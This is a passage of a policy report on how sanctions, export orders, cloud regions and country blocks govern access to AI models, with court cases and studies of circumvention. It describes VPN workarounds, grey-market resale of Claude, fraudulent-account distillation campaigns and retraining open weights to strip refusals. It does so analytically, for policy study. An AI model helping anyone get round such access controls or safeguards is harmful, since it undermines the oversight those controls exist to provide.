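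A permission doesn't restore a service by itself. The company still has to decide that the licence covers its product and find a bank willing to process the payments. For a company with few paying customers in Tehran, this isn't worth the legal fees. GitHub was unusual in wanting every programmer in the world on its site.

The Iranian licence also does not cover AI. GitHub still lists Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Russia, Belarus and occupied parts of Ukraine as places where nobody may sell or export Copilot, its AI programming assistant, without authorisation. Programmers in Iran can therefore store code on GitHub but cannot use Copilot. When the United States relaxed its controls on Syria, GitHub restored the full service there and added Copilot.

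On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned the refinery of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent, according to WorldECR (2025). Because of the sanctions, Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's email, Teams meeting software and other services in India, which also cut Nayara off from its own data.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and complained to the press about Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing, and the court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred (Rediff, 2025). Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara,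 Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

No judge decided whether the EU's sanctions required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's service. Microsoft probably did more than they required, because a company with so much business in Europe would hardly have responded to a court notice in Delhi by reversing, within two days, a suspension it thought compulsory. If the sanctions did require the suspension, Microsoft accepted a legal risk in Europe by restoring the service. In either case, it backed down once refusing had consequences for the company, and a smaller customer without lawyers in Delhi might have stayed offline for months.

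A state can also penalize companies by law for refusing service. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 the United States put Bank Melli, which belongs to the Iranian state, back under sanctions, and the German phone company Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. The branch couldn't do business without telephones and internet. According to the Dutch law firm Kneppelhout, Telekom risked American sanctions itself, and its group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

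A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep serving Bank Melli Iran until the ordinary notice periods ended, and the appeal court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a customer can rely on the blocking statute in an ordinary civil case and that a court can annul a termination made to comply with the American sanctions. If the evidence suggests this motive, the company has to show that it had another one. Steptoe warned European companies in *First Court of Justice Judgment to Interpret EU Blocking Statute* that they might now have to justify ending such contracts.

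But the judges also told national courts to weigh the company's likely losses and consider whether it had asked the European Commission for an exemption. This approach makes sense, since Telekom could otherwise have had to risk half its group's turnover to keep one bank's phone line running. It also weakens the statute most where American pressure is strongest.

The statute would have done little for Europeans who lost Fable 5. It covers only listed foreign laws, mainly the American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and it binds European companies, not a developer in San Francisco. A European cloud company that resold the model couldn't have kept it running once the developer withdrew it.

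### Country lists and ownership rules

A supported-country list is the easiest filter for an AI developer to apply, since it only has to check the user's network address and perhaps the payment card. By 2025, companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already couldn't buy Anthropic's services, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was unavailable in China too, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Some of these exclusions closely follow sanctions, but American law at that time did not generally forbid selling a chatbot subscription to someone in Shanghai. The developers excluded China for wider reasons, including security and the risk of copying.

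Anthropic added its ownership rule in September 2025 because subsidiaries in third countries had been getting around the country list. It argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services wherever it operates, and that such companies could also distil Anthropic's models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited its sales in this way. The rule could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

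This is only partly over-compliance. Avoiding legal risk probably wouldn't be reason enough for a company to give up that much revenue. Anthropic also says openly that it wants democracies to lead in AI, and it campaigns for export controls, so its rule is closer to a private foreign policy than to caution about a government's rule.

The ownership test is simple, but it is only a rough measure of control, which is Anthropic's concern. A Chinese shareholder with 49 per cent and the right to choose the chief executive may run a company, while one with 51 per cent may leave the managers alone. Rosneft owned less than half of Nayara, so the EU named the refinery in its sanctions. Anthropic's rule can also apply below 50 per cent, because it covers any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its services, and majority ownership is only one example.

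Ownership is harder to judge through a chain of companies. Suppose a Beijing firm owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a factory in Milan. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing firm 36 per cent of the factory, so the factory looks acceptable. But the Beijing firm controls the holding company, which controls the factory, so a test based on control gives the opposite answer. Anthropic's concern with control is a reason to refuse the factory, and a cautious sales team would surely do so.

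Each kind of filter excludes different people.

| User | Supported-country list | Ownership rule | Rule by nationality, such as the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| German engineer in the Shanghai office of a German carmaker | Refused | Admitted | Refused |
| Swedish engineer in Gothenburg, at a carmaker with a Chinese majority owner | Admitted | Refused | Refused |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American firm in Texas | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
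| American citizen in Texas, at a firm with a Chinese majority owner | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |

The ownership rule takes some research, but only once for each corporate customer, while a rule by nationality requires facts about every individual.

### Employers as the filter

Employers already have to know where their staff work and usually whether they need a visa. A developer can therefore pass much of the sorting of users to its corporate customers by making them responsible for who uses their accounts.

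GitHub's terms give employers a reason to restrict their own staff. If an organisation's key people or members have sufficient ties to a sanctioned region, GitHub may restrict the organisation's account and its owner's. GitHub judges location from network addresses and payment history, among other things, and states that it doesn't use nationality or ethnicity. It also warns that travelling in a sanctioned region can affect a user's account until they leave. A multinational with three programmers in Crimea could therefore lose access for all its staff, so the safe policy is to keep those three off the service.

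The employer then faces the same choices as the developer, but for its own offices. It can give every office an assistant that is lawful everywhere, which may mean a weaker one. It can allow the best model in some offices and block it in others, as Tata Consultancy Services may sometimes have to do with Claude. Or it can ban the tool for everyone, as Alibaba did with Claude Code, although Alibaba was itself subject to Anthropic's rule and had its own reasons.

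Splitting staff by office is fairly easy, but splitting them by citizenship is much harder. Colleagues on one team would have different tools, and American law limits how far an employer can treat workers differently because of citizenship or national origin unless another law requires it. An employer that isn't sure whether an order requires different treatment may well decide that nobody on the team gets the model. This is like choosing the stricter filter in the sorting example, except that the employer loses work instead of sales.

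## Does the location of the cloud decide who can use a model?

The location of the cloud has less effect on who can use a model than customers tend to expect. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, AWS offered it in two regions, northern Virginia and Stockholm. Three days later, AWS cut off access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Customers of the Stockholm region lost access because of a letter from Washington and regained it because of a second one. The Japanese IT firm Classmethod described its 1 July test of the restored service in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

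People who ask where an AI service "is" may mean any of four things.

| Question | What settles it | A customer of the Stockholm region in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the provider store the data? | The storage setting and the developer's retention rules | Anthropic required a 30-day copy, outside AWS's systems |
| Where does the model run? | The routing setting | Possibly outside Sweden, since AWS also offered global routing |
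| Who may use it? | The developer's terms and any state order | Nobody, from 12 June until the model returned |
| Which state can give the operator orders? | The operator's nationality, and where it has staff and buildings | The United States, over AWS and Anthropic; Sweden and the EU, over the data centre |

Regional settings deal with storage and processing. They were no help in June because the order was about users.

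### What regional settings promise

Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can choose between American and global processing, but Anthropic currently offers storage only in the United States. A bank in Milan therefore can't keep its data in Europe this way. American processing suits American customers who must not send data abroad. They can restrict a workspace to it, so that a request for global processing returns an error, and each answer includes a field naming the geography where the model ran.

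Europeans who need European processing have to buy Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists AWS hosting in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and Google hosting in all of these except Canada. It lists Microsoft hosting only in the United States, with Europe "coming soon", but elsewhere on the page Anthropic tells Europeans they can choose country-specific options on all three clouds, so Microsoft customers may want to check before signing. Anthropic guarantees that data sent to a regional endpoint, an address that accepts requests for one area, is stored and processed in that area. A global endpoint sends each request wherever there is spare capacity.

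The area in which a prompt is processed may be broader than a customer assumes. If a German company uses AWS's EU-wide routing from Frankfurt, AWS may process the prompt in another EU country. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that stored data stay in the original region by default, but anything AWS keeps to detect abuse stays in the region that processed the request. This is fine for a company that must keep data in the EU, but not for one that must keep them in Germany.

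OpenAI separates the same two promises for ChatGPT. Its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes data residency as a promise about where data is stored, which eligible customers can extend to where the model runs. Even then, OpenAI may store workspace names, billing information and user logins outside the region. It may also process some data elsewhere temporarily, and a web search or connected app can send data to other companies' systems.

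Fable 5 came with a larger exception. To use it on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep this data for 30 days and have people review some of it, to spot misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal. AWS warned customers that the data would leave its "data and security boundary", so a company could choose AWS's Stockholm region and still have its prompts copied to Anthropic in San Francisco. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers' usual security monitoring of Bedrock would miss the change unless they added a new source of logs.

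AWS has since dropped this arrangement. Its documentation calls the June setting "legacy", and AWS says it does not currently support sharing content with developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself now holds the retained prompts. But retention is still a condition of using Anthropic's strongest models. In an announcement about GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work, AWS (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model". Such models have extra rules on retention, safety review and access "wherever they're offered". Large customers can join a programme that will let them keep the data in a cloud environment they control, but the developer's rules still apply there.

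### American orders and European data centres

An American court can order an American company to hand over data that it keeps in Stockholm. The law used to be unclear. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails that it stored in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeal court agreed that an American warrant did not cover them.

The 2018 CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a warrant or another legal demand, wherever the data are stored. A provider can sometimes ask a judge to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The GDPR may create such a conflict, since it restricts handing over data on a foreign court's order without an international agreement. The Act can also apply to a European provider that does enough business in the United States.

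The companies admit that they can't rule this out. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. AWS reports that, since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. These are the companies' own accounts of the past, but they suggest that the risk to an ordinary business is small.

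Customers can limit a cloud provider's access to their stored files by encrypting them with keys that the provider doesn't have. This works less well for AI, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it.

In June, Lutnick used export law, not the CLOUD Act, which makes companies disclose data but does not let anyone switch off a service. His order took effect in Stockholm through Anthropic, which asked AWS to withdraw the model. If a Swedish company had owned the data centre, Anthropic would have had to ask that company to do the same.

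Moving the model would not have satisfied the order either, because routing settings do not control access by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on their users' nationality.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

ActuIA reported that the shutdown revived a European debate about technological dependence. Cloud companies usually respond to this concern by offering a sovereign cloud, a service whose contracts, staff and sometimes ownership are meant to keep foreign governments out. The products sold under this name vary considerably.

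AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from the rest of AWS and is run by German companies and staff who live in the EU. AWS says it could keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it, so the US government can still give orders to the parent company. German managers might refuse to carry out an order that broke German law. That is a real obstacle, but it hasn't been tested in a dispute of this kind. AWS also warns that services there may differ from those described in its general documentation.

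In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost in court. The promise to sue has some value, especially to a government customer that might otherwise hear nothing until the service stopped. But a company normally has to obey an order while challenging it, unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic had a few hours to comply in June, and the one customer lawsuit had produced no ruling by the time the controls ended.

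In France, local companies run American cloud software themselves. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. France's SecNumCloud security standard caps any one non-European shareholder at 24 per cent and all of them together at 39 per cent. An American order therefore can't reach the operator through its owner, which would be the simplest route, but the operator still needs software updates from the United States.

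None of these arrangements would have kept Fable 5 running. A European operator would have needed a copy of the weights and the willingness to defy both Anthropic and the Commerce Department. The weights would remain an American item under the export rules even in Brandenburg, and an operator that ignored those rules could lose its supply of American chips. Anthropic would also have little reason to sign a contract that let an operator keep running the model in defiance of those rules. A sovereign cloud therefore protects a customer's data better than it protects access to someone else's model.

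### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese laboratory that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent time on them over the internet. The chips stay where they are legal, such as in a data centre in Virginia, while the person using them is in Shenzhen. A 2009 opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left such rentals outside the export rules.

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify each year that they had a system for it. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could then have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

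Public comments closed that April. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one on AI training. He had issued the other, on identity checks, in January 2021. Commerce does not seem to have finished the rule, since members of Congress were still proposing identity checks in June 2026.

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. The bill would allow export law to control "remote access" as well as exports and re-exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

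Supporters talk mainly about chips, but the definition of remote access covers any "item". The weights of a closed American model probably qualify, so chatting with the model could count as remote access to them. If so, the Act would give Commerce the power that Lutnick assumed he had in June. It would also cover a Canadian in Seattle who uses a model running in Virginia, because the user must be a foreign person and away from the machine, but need not be abroad. The bill does not require identity checks, but cloud companies would need to do them because it would penalise companies for providing unlicensed access.

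Republican Senator Dave McCormick and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill with two colleagues in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, argues that the 2018 export law "does not explicitly address" remote access. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby lists the Senate vote as pending. In August, two other senators introduced a package of four export-control bills, described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), that contained nothing on renting chips.

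Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026, and accounts of it differ. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that the bill would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using US data centres to train AI models. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let the companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, because existing law stops them from giving customers' records to the government. The sponsors' remarks fit both descriptions, so the bill may do both. Voluntary reporting would be the weaker measure, since a company that never checks its customers has little to report. The bill had no number at the end of June and has not become law.

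BIS acted first, with its November rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. That should make renting in Malaysia harder. Because the licence applies to the export of the chip, the rule seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones the Cloud Security Act addresses.

### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on a company that answers requests and can refuse them. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded a Chinese developer's open-weight model can run it on its own computers without sending requests to anyone, and neither Beijing nor the developer can withdraw it. Its patients' data don't go to China either, as they might if staff used the developer's app. Beijing could still stop the developer from publishing the next version, so the hospital might be left with an ageing model.

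The hospital must still follow the GDPR when it handles patients' data and the AI Act when it uses the model in care. The developer may also have attached conditions to the licence, but it would have to sue to enforce them. If the hospital rents its computing power from an American cloud company, American orders can reach it again. AWS and Microsoft have hosted DeepSeek's R1 model since early 2025. A European who uses it there has moved from Chinese to American jurisdiction without changing the model.

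A commercial host is also easier to regulate than a private computer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that someone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its built-in refusals, but that a host's separate filters, usage limits and power to suspend accounts can still work afterwards. A state can require hosts in its territory to have these controls. When a model runs on someone's own machine with no supervisor, no shared system monitors it, and the remaining control is over the chips.

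### Checking where a model ran

A regulator or customer who insists on European processing needs some way to know that it happened. Ansari rates geofencing of processing as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all sell some form of it. This grade means only that the feature is in commercial use. The providers' location records, such as the field that Anthropic attaches to each answer, show where they admitted and routed a request, not which hardware handled it. Anthropic's field is good evidence if the provider is honest, and contracts and audits give large providers reason to be, but a dishonest operator could write "us" in it and run the model anywhere.

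Better evidence may come from sealed areas of a chip that produce a cryptographic statement of what ran inside them. Google and others already sell the hardware, but none of the four providers offered such proof to customers of their AI services when Ansari reviewed their documentation in May 2026. He expects the providers to offer it in two or three years, and certificates for each answer in five to ten. Both would prove which model ran and on what kind of hardware, but proving that the hardware was in Frankfurt would require additional evidence.

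Ansari also considers who might try to get around each control. Geofencing works against an operator with few resources but fails against a state, which can run the model on its own machines. Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty methods inadequate against a state that operates the service, and none fully adequate. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one grade on the other two.

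Some networks already split a single request among computers in different countries, with each computer doing only part of the model's work. The model then runs in several countries, so a rule that keeps processing inside the EU would have to apply to every computer involved.

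## How well do country blocks hold?

Country blocks on AI services let many people through. French and EU courts have accepted imperfect blocks before because they wanted to protect the public at home, and blocking most people was enough to do that. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from a few determined people needs a much tighter block.

### The standard that courts have set

In 2000 a French anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union sued the American web company Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. French law forbids such displays. Yahoo argued that it couldn't tell which visitors were in France, so the Paris court consulted three experts. They estimated that network addresses would correctly place about 70 per cent of French visitors. The exceptions included French customers of the internet provider AOL, whose connections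 seemed to come from Virginia. Two of the experts thought that asking visitors whose location was unclear to declare their nationality would raise the figure to about 90 per cent.

The court considered this good enough, and in November 2000 it gave Yahoo three months to block French visitors or owe 100,000 francs a day. One of the experts, Ben Laurie, soon published an apology because he thought people could easily get around the measures. Nobody found out how well they would have worked, because Yahoo announced in January 2001 that it would stop listing Nazi items for customers anywhere.

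The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard in 2019 in *Google v CNIL*, a case on the "right to be forgotten". France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove search results from every national version of its site. The court did not require worldwide removal, but it told Google to use measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the Union from reaching the removed links. Google had offered to filter results by IP address, and the court left French judges to decide whether that was enough.

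In *Google v Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court found that removing results only from Google's Canadian site was not enough. Equustek, a small British Columbia technology company, had accused its former distributor Datalink of relabelling its products and copying its designs. Datalink left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. The court upheld an order to remove Datalink's websites from Google's results worldwide. Later that year a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

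The courts disagreed partly because the harm happened in different places. The Paris court was concerned with what people in France could see, so a block in France dealt with most of the problem. In the Canadian case, Equustek lost money whenever Datalink made a sale in any country. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT resembles the French case, since the regulator was protecting the data of people in Italy. The US order of June 2026 is closer to the Canadian case, because a hostile intelligence officer could use Fable 5 from anywhere.

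Lutnick's order allowed no margin of error, so if Anthropic had blocked 90 per cent of foreign users, it would still have been liable for the rest. If he had only asked Anthropic to seriously discourage foreign use, the company could probably have refused connections from abroad that evening and kept most Americans online.

### What a company can check

Companies have four common ways to work out where a user is or comes from.

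| Check | What it adds | Cost to privacy | Who it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The apparent location of the connection | Low, since any website sees the address | Travellers, and staff whose employer sends their traffic through another country |
| Payment card | The country of the user's bank | Moderate, since it ties the account to a real name | Migrants who kept their old bank, and people without a card |
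| Phone number | The country of the phone company, and a limit on how many accounts one person opens | Moderate | Migrants and travellers who kept their old number |
| Identity document, sometimes with a selfie | Nationality, and some proof that the holder is present | High, since a leak exposes documents that are hard to replace | People without a document that the company accepts |

A company can combine these checks. For example, early ChatGPT users needed both a network address and a phone number from a permitted country. Requiring every check to agree catches more barred users, but it also blocks legitimate ones, such as a Kenyan nurse in Lyon who still pays with a card from Nairobi. None of the four checks reliably shows who employs the user.

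The network address is the weakest check because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be somewhere else. A company can block known VPN services, but few do. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites that European age-check laws might affect. One blocked VPN users, two checked the ages of visitors from every country, and the other 151 did neither. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that blocking VPNs also turns away lawful customers, since many employees need one to reach their employer's systems.

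Age checks raise similar problems of privacy and accuracy, and governments have tried them on a large scale. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) reports that 25 American states had age-check laws in force by January 2026. It compares identity documents, software that estimates age from a face, and digital credentials. Face software doesn't help with nationality, but a digital credential could, because it can prove one fact, such as citizenship, without revealing the user's name. However, a developer would have to accept credentials from nearly every government, including some it doesn't trust.

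Anthropic has begun asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie. These checks could eventually let it obey an order like the June one without shutting out everyone, but hundreds of millions of people would first have to hand over their documents, including Americans whom the order didn't restrict.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's ban began suddenly and applied in only one country, which made its effects easier for economists to study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian GitHub users with 6,407 in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new software release. They were back to normal by the third day, and developers who listed no organisation showed no change.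 Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people had lost time looking for a way around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. Less experienced developers produced slightly more code without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it. The economists' explanation is that ChatGPT often got code wrong in 2023 and beginners didn't notice.

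The new results are more reliable than the 50 per cent drop. That figure came from two days of data, and only about one developer in forty published a release on a given day.

Both versions give the same estimates of how Italians reacted. The economists used data from other EU countries to predict what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where the busiest day is 100. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, barely changed, but use of a harder-to-detect version rose by about 9 per cent. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, also found a jump in VPN searches, which fell back once ChatGPT returned.

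Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and neither study could count how many Italians kept using the chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so the ban probably held better in offices than at home. Italian developers still had GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. Their steady output could mean that they got around the ban, switched to Copilot or didn't yet depend on ChatGPT.

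### Scientific papers from blocked countries

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of its use in scientific papers from such countries. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The classifier learned to detect patterns in the early chatbot's writing, such as frequent use of the word "delve". The researchers then applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

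By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent from countries where ChatGPT was legal. Before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged only 2 to 5 per cent in either group, too few to explain the gap. Legal Chinese chatbots don't explain it either, because the first major one opened to the general public only at the end of August.

In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only widely available chatbot of its kind, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. Over the whole period to March 2024, use in blocked countries was about 8 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2 points higher in a second collection that covers fields such as computing, physics and mathematics.

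The block can't have made Chinese scientists use ChatGPT more. They probably wanted it more because they publish in English as a foreign language. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2 points higher where OpenAI had blocked the service. But over 80 per cent of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so this mostly compares China with its neighbours, and Chinese scientists may be under more pressure to publish abroad than Korean ones. The study shows that the block didn't keep Chinese use below the level elsewhere, but not how much higher Chinese use would have been without it.

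Polishing an abstract also takes only one or two requests, which a scientist can make on a borrowed account. A company that wants to build a product on an American model needs reliable access every day, and the study doesn't measure how well the block prevents that.

These studies cover the first sixteen months of ChatGPT. Since then, OpenAI tightened its blocking of API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024, Anthropic added its ownership rule in 2025, and people in China can now legally use strong domestic models. More recent evidence comes from VPN demand, resale prices and the companies' counts of accounts they have caught. These numbers are larger, but nobody has repeated the careful comparisons of 2023.

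### VPN demand after age-check laws

British adult websites had to start checking ages on 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before that date to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November the number had fallen to around 900,000, so over half of the increase had gone. Recorded visits to adult sites from Britain also fell, but this overstates the real drop because British visitors using a VPN appear to be in another country.

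*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared searches in US states that had passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by 48 per cent. Searches for VPNs rose by 24 per cent. Many people apparently found it easier to switch to another site than to get around the block.

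AI users can switch too. A programmer in Shanghai whom Anthropic refuses can use a Chinese model, which may be nearly as good for ordinary work. Switching makes the block look more effective, because fewer people try to get past it, but Anthropic also loses a customer without denying them much.

### Unauthorised resale in China

American models are on sale in China despite the blocks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found services that resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. They advertise openly on shopping, messaging and code-sharing platforms. In the article, Qian doesn't estimate how many customers they have, so the size of the trade is unknown.

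Access to Claude in China can cost much less than legal access elsewhere, partly because some of the accounts behind it were paid for with stolen cards, so the block doesn't price anyone out. Smuggled goods, by contrast, usually cost more than legal ones, because the smuggler must cover extra costs and risks.

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for computer security, tested 17 of these services and found that many supplied a different model from the one they advertised. A model that one service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a set of medical questions, while the real one scored almost 84 per cent. The resellers also keep every prompt and answer, and several Chinese developers told Qian that selling this data is the real business. A programmer who uses such a service for coding may be handing over an employer's source code. The model's developer sees only the reseller's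 accounts, not the people who use them.

Qian concluded that each new check by Anthropic created a new market for getting around it and did not reduce unauthorised use overall. The claim about new markets is well supported, since sellers also found ways past the identity checks. The claim about overall use is harder to establish without a count of users. If resellers could easily get real access, they would have less reason to pass off cheaper models as Claude, although some would still do it for the extra profit.

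### Distillation campaigns

The largest leaks that companies have reported are campaigns to distil their models, which means training another model on their models' answers. Distillation is also a normal way for developers to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges (a request and its answer) by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. One resale network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini.

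The White House took up the complaint in a memo on 23 April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. Kratsios mentioned tens of thousands of accounts but gave no total for the exchanges. According to ASIS International, a security industry association, he also warned that the rivals could remove security measures and sell products that match American models on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

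On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on the campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

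Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures. According to CyberScoop, the company now accused seven laboratories in China of distillation and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Only one of the distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

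| Statement in 2026 | Accused | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| White House memo, April | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Tens of thousands of accounts |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September | Six Chinese companies | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) in millions of interactions since late 2024 |
| Anthropic, September | Seven laboratories in China | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone, from more than 3,500 accounts |

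Anthropic has a stake in these figures, because it campaigns for export controls and competes with some of the companies it accuses. It says it traced the February campaigns through technical records, in some cases with support from other companies. The US agencies later named all three laboratories. Their agreement is useful but not fully independent, since developers share evidence with them. None of the statements shows how much the accused laboratories' models improved.

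The figures also count only what Anthropic detected. Alibaba's total is about nine times the February total for three laboratories, but some of the difference may come from better detection. Nobody knows how much went unnoticed, so the figures can't show what share of unauthorised use the block stops.

Developers can see how heavily each account uses a model without knowing the user's nationality or location, which makes it practical to limit heavy use. In the February cases, the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each over a whole campaign, but at the peak of the campaign attributed to Alibaba, they averaged around 850 each per day. Programmers who leave AI agents running all day also send hundreds of requests, however, so a low limit would affect them as well.

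The leaks can expose people inside the blocked country too. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' live conversations to Claude, including some that contained sensitive information, and trained on its replies. If this is right, people in China who had chosen a Chinese chatbot were sending private details to an American company that refuses to serve them.

### What a leaky block still achieves

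A block that people can get around works best on those who don't much want the service. Most British readers who lost access to some American news sites after the GDPR didn't come back when the sites reopened, and presumably few used a VPN in the meantime. Italian developers and Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT more, so blocking it had less effect.

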